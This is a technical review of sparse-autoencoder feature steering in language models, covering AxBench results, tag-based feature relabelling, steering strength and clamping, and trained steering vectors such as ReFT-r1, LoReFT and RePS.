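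After selecting features by Δ Token Confidence, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from the selection, with a confidence interval that includes zero. They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the best steering features. However, they used the gain in place of the steering score itself, and the two can rank SAEs differently. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.25. The first still steers much better, but its gain is 100% and the second's is 150%. A correlation near zero with the gains is therefore compatible with a positive correlation between interpretability and the scores after selection, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

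## Relabelling features with tagged text

Arad and colleagues blamed the SAEs' low scores on AxBench's choice of features, but the labels may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues conceded that poor labels were part of the reason, but they didn't measure how much the labels lowered the scores.

A low steering score doesn't show whether the feature or its label is bad, because the judge looks only for the concept that the label names. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise the same objection to interpretability tests based on written explanations, such as the one Wang and colleagues used. Users often have no independent measure of a label's accuracy. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) relied on Neuronpedia's labels to sort features into categories, although the labels had no quality scores and calculating them would have taken too much computing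 power.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation by relabelling features. They took the new labels from tags people had put on their own forum posts, so they did not need a language model to infer what a set of passages had in common.

### How the pipeline matches features to tags

The posts come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag each post by topic. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb" (Major League Baseball). Jørgensen and Hansen used eleven forums, including academia, cooking, history, law, physics and sports. They cleaned each post, added the comments below it, and ran the text through Gemma-2-9B-it and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 features.

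For every post and feature, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature was active. This turns a feature into a simple classifier, which predicts that a post has a given tag if the share is above a threshold. The possible thresholds run from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points.

Measuring the share of tokens probably favors features that respond to a topic over those that respond to a single word. If a 200-token post contains "baseball" four times, a feature for that word alone is active on 2% of the tokens, below the lowest threshold. A feature that is also active on "inning", "pitcher" and much of the text between them can easily exceed that threshold.

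The next step scores how well each feature's predictions match each tag. The usual F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really have the tag, with recall, the share of tagged posts that the feature flags. It depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use a calibrated F1 score, which treats all tags as equally common:

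$$F1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + r\,FP + FN}, \qquad r = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $TP$ is the number of tagged posts the feature flags, $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses, and $FP$ is the number of untagged posts it flags. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and the score is calculated as if this share were $\pi_0$ for every tag. When $r = 1$, the fraction is the ordinary F1 score.

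Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so $\pi = 0.01$. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which makes $r$ about 10.1. The table compares two thresholds for an invented baseball feature.

| Threshold | Tagged posts flagged | Tagged posts missed | Untagged posts flagged | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

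The ordinary score is better at the lower threshold, where the feature finds more of the baseball posts. The calibrated score counts each wrongly flagged post about ten times, so it is better at the higher threshold, and the feature's score for this tag is 0.50. If 1,000 posts had the tag instead of 100, and the feature flagged tagged and untagged posts at the same rates as before, the ordinary score at the 20% threshold would rise to 0.74, while the calibrated score would stay at 0.26.

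Many false positives aren't really errors, because people don't tag every topic they mention. Someone who asks about applying for a PhD in Europe may tag the post "phd" but not "europe", so a feature for Europe gets a false positive for a correct response. Penalising false positives heavily can still help if, as Jørgensen and Hansen expect, such side topics take up less of a post than its main topic. The penalty raises the threshold until the feature flags only posts that are largely about Europe, whose writers are more likely to have used the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen report that a low $\pi_0$ helped the pipeline greatly.

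Three filters then reduce the list of pairs:

- The tag must appear on at least 50 posts. With only a few tagged posts, one or two of them can change the score a lot, and among 131,000 features some will match a rare tag by chance.
- The feature must have an output score of at least 0.001, which means that amplifying it makes its own top tokens more likely.
- Of the remaining pairs, the pipeline keeps the 50 with the highest calibrated F1 scores.

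The minimum number of posts may matter more than the calibration. The ordinary F1 score gave poor results at first but seemed to work well in a later run. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect this was because they had raised the minimum from 20 posts to 50 in between.

### Scores with the new labels

Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated the pairs at layers 17 and 32 with AxBench's three ratings. They steered with each feature on 20 instructions, at a strength chosen separately for each pair. They also gave the model the same instructions with a prompt to include the same topic in its replies. They had tuned the pipeline's settings by hand to raise the concept score, using layer 32 and seven of the forums. Layer 17 and the other four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) are a fairer test because they were not used for tuning.

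On several forums, the relabelled features matched AxBench's overall scores for LoRA, which were 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31. Those scores are roughly three and four times those of AxBench's own SAE features, which were 0.191 and 0.140 respectively. If a typical successful reply scores 1.2, an average of 0.6 means that about half the replies had no zero in any of the three ratings.

Prompting still scored higher overall, but the features introduced the topic almost as well, as measured by the concept score. They lost most of their points because the replies were less relevant or less fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production. They see more value in it for research, where it can test what a feature does.

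When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their official Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, unlike Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores. More lenient scoring therefore doesn't explain the increase.

### Labels, features and easier topics

The judge may simply understand "baseball" better than a description of a token pattern. The model probably does too, since prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the judge's understanding can't be the whole explanation. Of the three ratings, only the concept score depends on the label, and a clearer label should help the judge recognize the concept in both prompted and steered replies. But the gap between the two methods' concept scores mostly closed with the new labels.

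This is a good argument that the judge isn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that correct labels closed the gap. The topics may also suit steering better than punctuation and syntax, so replacing such concepts with topics could narrow the gap even if every old label had been accurate.

To hold the source of the labels constant, Jørgensen and Hansen also scored the features their pipeline had selected on the features' original Neuronpedia labels. These features steered better than random features with Neuronpedia labels, even without the output-score filter, so at least part of the gain must come from which features the pipeline selects. It may pick features that steer better, or features with a clear topic that Neuronpedia had already labelled correctly. The paper's discussion doesn't divide the total gain between better features, better labels and easier topics.

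Removing the output-score filter also made little difference. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, because the remaining steps depend only on when a feature is active, not on how it affects the output. AxBench's SAE-A also chose features by how well they detected a concept, and it steered no better than the original features.

Two differences between the methods could explain this. SAE-A had to find a feature for every concept on AxBench's list, while the pipeline could drop any tag without a close match. SAE-A also used a feature's highest activation in each text, so it could select a feature that responds to one telltale word. The pipeline's share-of-tokens measure makes such features less likely to be selected, and Arad and colleagues found that features tied closely to particular words rarely had high output scores. The pipeline may therefore have removed many poor steering features before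 any filtering by output score.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks, and found that the features with the highest statistical scores for a concept were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's direction for the target behavior tended to steer about equally well. The study relates this to feature splitting, where a dictionary spreads one concept over several features, and suggests including these related features. If a dictionary splits baseball this way, the feature that best matches the tag may miss part of the concept that its neighbors could supply.

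### Which concepts the result covers

The pipeline selects concepts by how well they match features in the dictionary, so tags without a well-matched feature never reach the steering test. If a forum had 200 eligible tags, 131,000 features would give about 26 million possible tag-feature pairs, of which the pipeline would keep 50. The scores therefore show that some features steer well towards a topic if they have the right label, but not how often someone who starts with a topic would find such a feature.

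The 50 pairs may also cover fewer than 50 topics, because the procedure as described doesn't prevent several features from matching "baseball", or one feature from matching both "baseball" and "mlb".

The requirement of 50 posts may make the topics easier still. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that popular tags are probably common outside Stack Exchange too. An SAE gains more from learning a topic that appears often in its training data, so popular topics are more likely to have a feature than rare ones.

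Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The only other method they ran on their own topics was prompting, which scored higher. The LoRA scores come from AxBench, which used different concepts and slightly different layers. LoRA might also have done better on simple topics, as prompting did, so similar scores in the two studies don't show that SAE steering and LoRA are equally good. LoReFT, another trained method in AxBench, scored higher than LoRA at both layers.

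Without DiffMean scores on the same topics, the study can't show whether SAE features gave better steering directions than subtracting mean activations would have. This comparison would have been especially useful because relabelling requires labelled texts, which removes much of the SAE's advantage of working without them. The same tagged posts could have been used to compute the DiffMean vectors.

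The method's success may also depend on the model and the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same approach on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SAEs from Llama Scope, another public collection, and couldn't steer the model well.

### When a feature is active and what it causes

Jørgensen and Hansen also use steering to check their labels. A feature might match the tag "baseball" only because of a quirk of the sports forum. If amplifying the feature makes the model write about baseball in reply to unrelated instructions, a quirk becomes a much less likely explanation. Other researchers use steering in the same way, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) observes that such checks depend heavily on how well steering works. It asks whether, at some strengths, the output might change in ways that the feature's activations and description don't suggest.

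Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give an example from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model that often replies with a disclaimer about being an AI when a user asks it about itself. They labelled one feature "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on such disclaimers. They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while adding the feature's direction at several strengths, with 96 replies at each.

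Without steering, 87.5% of the replies contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature down to −1000 reduced this to 3.1%, as expected from its label. Contrary to the label, turning it up also reduced the share, to 34.4% at 500 and to zero at 1000. At 1000, the model instead wrote in a contemplative voice about the nature of thought.

However, the steered text was often poor. At a strength of 500, only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A simpler check for very short replies and words or characters repeated many times in a row found no problems. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that such simple checks, which are common in steering research, can lead researchers to mistake damaged text for a successful change of style.

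They consider a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it a clearer case. Its label describes disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At a strength of −200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Almost 89% of these replies passed the stricter check. But turning the feature down should reduce disclaimers if the label is right, so only the switch to "we" is unexpected. The Gemma result shows that the label is incomplete, a weaker criticism than the Qwen result supports.

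The labels may also have been too narrow. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen derived them from the model's answers to a small set of questions rather than from a broad collection of text. When they relabelled the Qwen feature blind, using the same answers, they got two further labels. Texts from a wider range of sources might have revealed the feature's contemplative side before anyone steered with it.

Features can also have joint effects that can't be predicted from their separate labels. The researchers turned down the Qwen disclaimer feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". In 7 of 72 replies, the model then wrote recipes and instructions for changing a tire with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 6 of 2,400 replies when random directions changed the activations by a similar amount, and in 1 of 90 when the philosophy feature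 alone was turned down enough to cause a similar change. With so few cases, it is uncertain whether turning down all three features has a larger effect than turning down one.

It is unclear how common such misleading labels are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features for similar switches and found no other convincing cases. But their screening rule couldn't have detected the original Qwen case, and steering strengths that changed the style of Qwen's replies usually damaged the text as well. They therefore give no estimate.

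The high concept scores for the tagged features suggest that topic labels such as "baseball" may be more reliable guides to steering than labels for a manner of speaking. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also raises the question of whether a feature has similar effects in different contexts. Jørgensen and Hansen partly covered this by using 20 varied instructions for each feature. However, they scored each feature at its best steering strength, so their averages would not show whether a feature that matches its label at one strength does something else at another.

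## Steering strength and the way a feature is applied

Steering with a suitable, accurately labeled feature can still fail if the strength is too low or too high, or if the activation is edited in the wrong way. AxBench's low SAE scores might therefore come from how the features were applied rather than from the features themselves. Later experiments varied the steering strength, how it was chosen, and the type of edit.

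### From a factor to a change in the activation

To steer with feature $i$, AxBench adds $s\, m_i\, d_i$ to the activation $h$. Here $s$ is the steering factor, $m_i$ is the feature's largest recorded activation, and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1.

*Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI*, a post on LessWrong, gives 125.39 as the largest recorded activation of a Gemma Scope feature that responds to dogs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The steering factor multiplies this value, so a factor of 0.4 adds a vector of length 50, and a factor of 2 adds one of length 251.

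A vector of length 50 would be gentle for the dog feature but can be far too much for another feature. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an Eiffel Tower feature whose largest recorded activation was 4.77, less than a tenth of that length. Multiplying by $m_i$ puts the two features on a similar scale.

A maximum is a single extreme value, and it depends on which texts the researchers ran. To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues recomputed the maximum activations, and the average score changed only from 0.165 to 0.152. A small effect is to be expected, because the search over 14 factors can make up for most errors in the maximum $m_i$. If $m_i$ is 20% too low, a factor 25% higher gives the same steering strength.

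### What happens as the factor rises

For every method in AxBench, the instruct score falls as the steering factor rises. The concept score rises at first, but in the earlier layers it then falls.

Part of the loss in relevance probably comes from the size of the steering vector, whatever its direction. Gemma and Llama models rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer uses it, so adding a large vector shrinks the original content, including what the model has computed about the user's request. Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to the activation and half as long. The sum is $\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} = 1.12$ times as long as the original activation, so after rescaling, the original content has 89% of its former size. If the steering vector is as long as the activation, 71% remains, and if it is twice as long, 45% remains.

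The later fall in the concept score probably happens because the text has broken down. Broken text may still contain the concept when the feature is at a late layer. For example, Arad and colleagues' feature for hair made the model repeat "hair". Their feature for "primary", at a much earlier layer, made the model repeat "school", which a judge looking for "primary" might well reject.

Louapre found that the best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature was about half the typical size of an activation at that layer. The range of usable strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, or 1.7 times the feature's maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. At 11, it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, apart from a possible leaning towards French food and culture, but clearly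 mentioned the tower at 11.

AxBench uses one factor for all of a concept's test instructions, so with these two prompts, one reply would fail at either strength. A factor in between might work for both, but a single factor is less likely to work for every prompt as the number of prompts grows.

Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have stayed coherent under much stronger steering than Llama. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation and still got readable replies, whereas steering Llama above about four times the maximum almost always produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain the difference. Anthropic's usable range of −5 to 5 for Claude came from multiple-choice questions, whose answers are very short, so it may include strengths that would ruin a longer reply.

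### Adding and clamping

Anthropic's bridge demonstration used clamping, while AxBench's main results use addition. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamp. They encode the activation, replace the chosen feature's strength with a target value $c$, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. All the other features cancel out, which leaves

$$h' = h + \left(c - f_i(h)\right) d_i ,$$

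where $f_i(h)$ is the strength the feature already had. Because the reconstruction error goes back in, this version avoids the damage that Bhalla and colleagues and Arad and colleagues caused by steering with the SAE's reconstruction alone.

Suppose the target for the dog feature is 1.5 times its maximum, or 188. On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping and addition both add 188. On a token about dogs where the feature is already at 100, addition still adds 188, while clamping adds 88. If the target is 63, half the maximum, clamping lowers the feature by 37 on that token. Minimum clamping treats the target as a floor, so it leaves the feature at 100.

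Wu and colleagues compared these versions on AxBench:

| How the feature was applied | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Addition | 0.165 |
| Addition with recomputed maximum activations | 0.152 |
| Minimum clamping | 0.090 |
| Clamping | 0.088 |

Clamping scored only about half as high as addition, which is odd. AxBench's instructions are usually unrelated to the concept, so the feature should be inactive on most tokens until the steering works, and the two edits are identical when the feature is inactive. Once the reply mentions the concept, clamping pushes less than addition at the same factor, but a higher factor could make up for this. Minimum clamping never pushes a feature down and scored almost the same as clamping, so the gap can't come from the cases where clamping does.

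A possible cause is that the clamping formula Wu and colleagues printed leaves out the SAE's activation function, which sets the strength of an inactive feature to zero. Without it, the edit subtracts the encoder's raw value, which can be well below zero. In the report's first example, the raw value of the "rivers" feature was −2. Clamping this feature to 0.1 should add 0.1, but subtracting the raw value adds $0.1 - (-2) = 2.1$. Clamping it to 1 adds 3 instead of 1, so a target ten times larger makes the edit only about 1.4 times larger.

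Wu and colleagues observed that small clamping factors acted like large ones, which is what this error would cause. If even the small factors steered strongly, many replies would have been damaged at every factor. This explanation is inferred from the printed formula, however, and the experiment's code may apply the activation function correctly. In that case, the low score has another cause.

Other results also make it doubtful that clamping is inherently worse. Jørgensen and Hansen, whose formula includes the activation function, reported scores for random Neuronpedia features that were largely consistent with AxBench's scores for addition. Louapre found that clamping the Eiffel Tower feature made the concept appear more often than addition did, with no loss of fluency. One reason may be that addition makes the feature strongest where the concept is already present. Adding 8 on a token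 where the feature is at its maximum of 4.77 brings the total to nearly 13, while clamping holds it at 8.

Louapre's result covers only one concept in one model, but he tested it carefully. He used half of Alpaca-Eval's roughly 800 instructions for tuning and the other half for the final evaluation. He scored replies on AxBench's three ratings with a newer judge model, GPT-OSS. He also tracked finer measures, such as how often three-word sequences recurred and how improbable the reply was under the unsteered model.

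He also tried steering with several Eiffel Tower features at once, in case the dictionary had split the concept among them. This worked only marginally better than a single well-chosen feature. Even after all this tuning, steering worked less well than using a system prompt to tell the model to always refer to the tower.

### Choosing a strength for each feature

AxBench already chose a steering factor for each concept, contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's description, so choosing strengths individually can't explain why their relabelled features scored so much higher. The amount of evidence used to choose each factor did change.

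Jørgensen and Hansen use 15 of their 20 replies per strength to choose the strength and the other five to score it, whereas AxBench uses five to choose. If a feature succeeds on one reply in seven, the chance that every selection reply at a given strength scores 0 is almost half with five replies and about 10% with 15.

Their range of strengths is less carefully adapted to the features, running from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 whatever a feature's maximum activation. For a feature with the dog feature's maximum, this range is 0.8 to 4.6 times the maximum. For one with a maximum of 40, even the lowest strength is 2.5 times the maximum, which may already be too strong.

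Better selection seems to achieve little by itself, because the random features with Neuronpedia labels went through the same procedure and still scored about as poorly as AxBench's. The improvement in that study must therefore come mainly from the features and labels. Louapre's results give no reason to think that clamping lowered the random features' scores enough to cancel out a gain from better selection.

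A coarser search doesn't seem to lower the scores much either. Wang and colleagues tried only six factors per concept, compared with AxBench's 14, and their unselected features scored about as well. This is only indirect evidence because they used different SAEs and concepts, but it makes it seem unlikely that AxBench's features scored badly just because its search missed the right strength.

### Predicting the required strength from the dictionary

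Searching for the strength at which to steer a feature requires generating many replies. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this strength before any steering, using only the SAE's decoder directions.

They studied refusal. For each model and layer, they began with the 300 features that were active more often on harmful requests than on neutral text, and dropped those that barely changed the model's output. They then steered with each remaining feature at eight strengths, from 0.25 to 20, on 100 requests. They defined the required strength as

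$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge 0.10\},$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is the share of requests the model refuses at strength $\alpha$. A feature's required strength is thus the lowest one tested that raises refusals by at least ten percentage points.

Their main predictor is neighbor density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. If a neighbor has a similarity of 0.4, steering with a strength of 10 also pushes the model by about 4 along the neighbor's direction. A feature with high neighbor density might therefore need less strength, because the pushes along its neighbors' directions add to the effect.

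The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between neighbor density and required strength, among features that reached the threshold. A negative value means features with higher neighbor density tended to need less strength. The AUROC is for separating features that needed a strength of 3 or less from those that needed more.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Reached threshold | Correlation | AUROC |
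|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,000 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,000 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,000 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | 0.822 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,000 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | 0.653 |
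| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 33,000 | 98 of 113 | about 0.01 | – |

In the Gemma models, the correlations are moderate at best and concern only the ranking of the features. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict the required strength itself, their predictors explained at most 7% of its variation on held-out features. They attribute this partly to the coarse set of strengths. At layer 20 of the 2B model with the smaller dictionary, 87 of the 88 features needed a strength of exactly 2, 3 or 5, which left little variation to predict.

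Neighbor density still predicted the required strength better than a steering test that takes little compute. With the larger dictionary at the same layer, neighbor density had a correlation of −0.435 with the required strength, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals at a strength of 1.

On Qwen3-8B, the relationship disappeared among the features that reached the threshold. When Khan and colleagues included the 15 that didn't, the correlation became positive, at 0.275. They conclude that geometry still predicts whether a Qwen feature can be steered at all. But features in crowded areas were more likely to fail, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma, so someone who applied the Gemma rule to Qwen would prefer the wrong features.

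The method also failed at layer 24 of the 2B model, close to the output. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the activations, which was about 2.5 times as large there as at layer 22. The same strengths therefore produced interventions about 2.5 times as large, and much of the text collapsed.

Refusal may be an unusually favorable case. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the neighbors of easily steered features were on average 3.4 times as closely aligned with the overall refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. The neighbors helped because they also promoted refusal. The neighbors of a feature for suspension bridges might concern tunnels or rivers, and steering towards those would do little to raise the concept score and could make the reply less relevant. Khan and colleagues left the study of such side effects for later work.

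The scoring also missed many refusals. A program searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and caught only 57.5% of the refusals an independent judge found in a sample of 160 replies, though it rarely mislabeled other replies as refusals. Khan and colleagues expect a better classifier to show a stronger relationship.

A reliable predictor would mainly save computing time on AxBench, because the benchmark already tries 14 factors for each concept, and the lowest strength that has some effect isn't necessarily the one that gives the best reply.

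### How much of the gap strength can explain

Changing the steering factor trades a feature's concept score against its relevance without improving the trade-off. Since ReFT-r1 had a higher concept score than SAE features at any given instruct score, no single factor for all the SAE features would have made them match it. Choosing a factor separately for each concept could help somewhat more, but AxBench already does this, and choosing more carefully seems to add little.

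Steering strength therefore probably explains only a small share of the 0.378-point gap between SAE features and ReFT-r1, and an even smaller share of the 0.729-point gap between SAE features and prompting.

Steering might work better if the strength changed with the prompt, or even from one token to the next. Louapre's two prompts show that a fixed strength can fail even when the feature works on both, and AxBench doesn't test varying the strength this way. But a fixed strength restricts the other methods too. ReFT-r1 also uses one factor per concept, and it still averages 0.543 with a direction learned from example responses.

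## What training a direction on example responses adds

ReFT-r1 and SAE features both steer with a single direction of length 1, and AxBench applies them in the same way, but ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543 and SAE features 0.165. The most likely reason is that the directions were trained for different goals. SAE training fits a decoder direction to reconstruct activations, regardless of what the model goes on to write. ReFT-r1's training adds the direction to the activations, runs the later layers, and adjusts the direction to make the model more likely to write a reply containing the concept, which is very close to the steering task.

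### How ReFT-r1 learns its direction

Wu and colleagues fit a separate direction $w$ for each concept. For every token of a training text, they take the dot product of the activation and the direction, and set negative values to zero:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w).$$

This works as a detector, much like an SAE's encoder without the bias. They then add the direction to the activation at every token, with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ largest values in the text:

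$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{Top-}k} a_j\Big)\, w .$$

With this change in place, the model computes the probability of each token $y_t$ of the example reply to the instruction $x$. The loss combines these probabilities with a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{Top-}k} a_i .$$

Suppose $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $k = 2$, and a text has four tokens with activations $(3, 4)$, $(5, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their dot products with $w$ are 5, 3, 1.2 and −0.2, so the detector gives 5, 3, 1.2 and 0. The two largest average 4, and the intervention adds $4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)$ to all four activations. The penalty is $1.2\lambda$, from the third token.

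If the example reply mentions a suspension bridge and adding $w$ makes those words more likely, the first term of the loss falls, so training moves $w$ towards directions that have this effect. The direction must also respond to some tokens in the text, or its strength would be zero. The penalty discourages it from responding to the other tokens. After training, the detector no longer sets the strength, and AxBench searches for a steering factor as it does for the other single-direction methods.

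The example replies show both the concept and the form the answer should take. For a concept about online gambling, one example pairs a request for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* with a GPT-4o-mini reply that compares them to table games and slot machines. AxBench then tests the steered model on producing the same kind of mixture. DiffMean also uses such replies, but it only averages their activations and never checks whether the resulting vector makes the replies more likely.

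### Why the supervised steering vector failed

The supervised steering vector (SSV) also learns by making example replies more likely, but its average score was only 0.026. It has no detector to set its strength and no sparsity penalty. Wu and colleagues found the SSV hard to steer with when its length was fixed at 1, so they exempted it from that constraint, but it still steered poorly.

Later work suggests that the steering strength used in training matters. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) multiplied the vector by a randomly drawn factor at each training step. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the factor along with the direction. The table compares the overall scores of these vectors with the SSV's. All three methods use one vector, apply it at every token and train it on the language-modelling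 loss alone.

| Factor during training | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 (SSV) | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Drawn at random | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Learned with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 |

A steering vector has to be long enough, relative to the activation it changes, to have an effect. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that training produced vectors with a length of about 20 to 30. They multiplied these by random factors from 2 to 20, a range they chose so that the result would roughly match the typical size of an activation. With the factor fixed at 1, training would have to make the vector itself that long. Random factors also push training towards a direction that works at many strengths, which suits a benchmark that tests 14 strengths.

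Bao and colleagues worked out how fast the factor $\alpha$ and the direction $v$ should change. One training step changes their product by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\, v + \alpha\, (\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v).$$

They require all three terms to stay at a steady size as the number of values in an activation, $n$, increases, so the two learning rates must be inversely proportional. They let the factor's rate grow with $\sqrt{n}$ and shrink the direction's rate to match. The factor also starts at a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, where $\sqrt{n}$ is about 45 for an activation of 2,000 values. A user can then steer with the learned factor and skip AxBench's search for a factor for each concept.

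The table doesn't isolate the effect of the factor, because the later vectors were also better tuned. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one that steered best on three development concepts. In these trials, scores varied much more with a fixed factor than with random ones, which suggests that training with a fixed factor is unreliable but can still work.

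The plain vector trained with random factors has no detector, yet it scored higher than ReFT-r1 at all four of AxBench's layers, with an average of 0.650. This is evidence against Wu and colleagues' suggestion that learning detection and steering together might be the key to better steering. ReFT-r1 may have beaten the SSV mainly because its training strength came from the activations, so it had a suitable size from the start. ReFT-r1's detector is still useful for finding the concept in text.

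### The cost of labelled examples

ReFT-r1 needs examples for every concept, but a language model can write them cheaply. Wu and colleagues estimate that 144 examples cost about $0.008. They trained ReFT-r1 on smaller sets for ten concepts, starting with three texts that contained the concept and three that didn't. At the earlier layers, scores rose with more examples but levelled off before 144, so a smaller set would often be enough.

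At this price, the examples for 16,000 concepts cost about $130, not counting training compute. Wu and colleagues used such a set to build two dictionaries of 16,000 directions, one with DiffMean and one with ReFT-r1, as replacements for an SAE. Each direction has a known label because the concept was chosen first, and users can add a concept without retraining the other directions.

The drawback is that someone has to name the concepts first. Wu and colleagues took all 16,000 from the labels of SAE features, so even the supervised dictionaries depended on an SAE for their list of concepts.

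Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the many labelled directions available to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 vector from its description. For concepts left out of this training, the predicted vectors at layer 20 scored 0.415 on the 2B model and 0.466 on the 9B model, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for vectors trained directly on those concepts. The predicted vectors still scored more than twice as high as SAE features.

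The directions can also transfer between models. Wu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 2B model's vectors to the 9B model's, and the mapped vectors scored 0.541. Vectors mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model scored 0.444. This suggests that the two models arrange these concepts in similar ways.

### LoReFT and LoRA

LoReFT and LoRA learn from the same kind of replies but can make more complicated changes than adding a fixed vector. LoReFT changes an activation by

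$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h W_1 + b - h W_2)\, W_2^\top ,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin matrices with four columns each in the version that Wu, Yu and colleagues tested. The columns of $W_2$ pick out four directions. With $\alpha = 1$, LoReFT removes what the activation had along these directions and writes in new values, which depend on the activation itself. It does this at four layers, but only for the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's weight matrices.

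LoReFT averaged 0.741 on AxBench, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. Better training closes most of that gap with a single steering vector, even though LoReFT's matrices are more flexible and hold about 32 times as many numbers. The best single vectors from Wu, Yu and colleagues averaged 0.720 over the same four layers.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Those vectors came from Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which Wu, Yu and colleagues published in May 2025. AxBench's original data uses different instructions for the texts with and without the concept. For RePS, each of the 72 training instructions has two replies, an ordinary one, $y$, and one that includes the concept, $y^c$. Training compares how likely the model is to write each reply.

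With the vector added, the model should prefer the reply with the concept:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y \mid x).$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$ or $|y^c|$, stops the length of a reply from deciding the comparison. The weight $\beta^+$ is larger when the unsteered model finds the concept reply unlikely:

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\ 1\big).$$

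The loss also works in the opposite direction. Here the program removes from each activation whatever lies along the steering direction, and the model should then prefer the ordinary reply. The score for this, $\Delta^-$, has the same form with the two replies swapped. With $\sigma$ as the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the full loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-).$$

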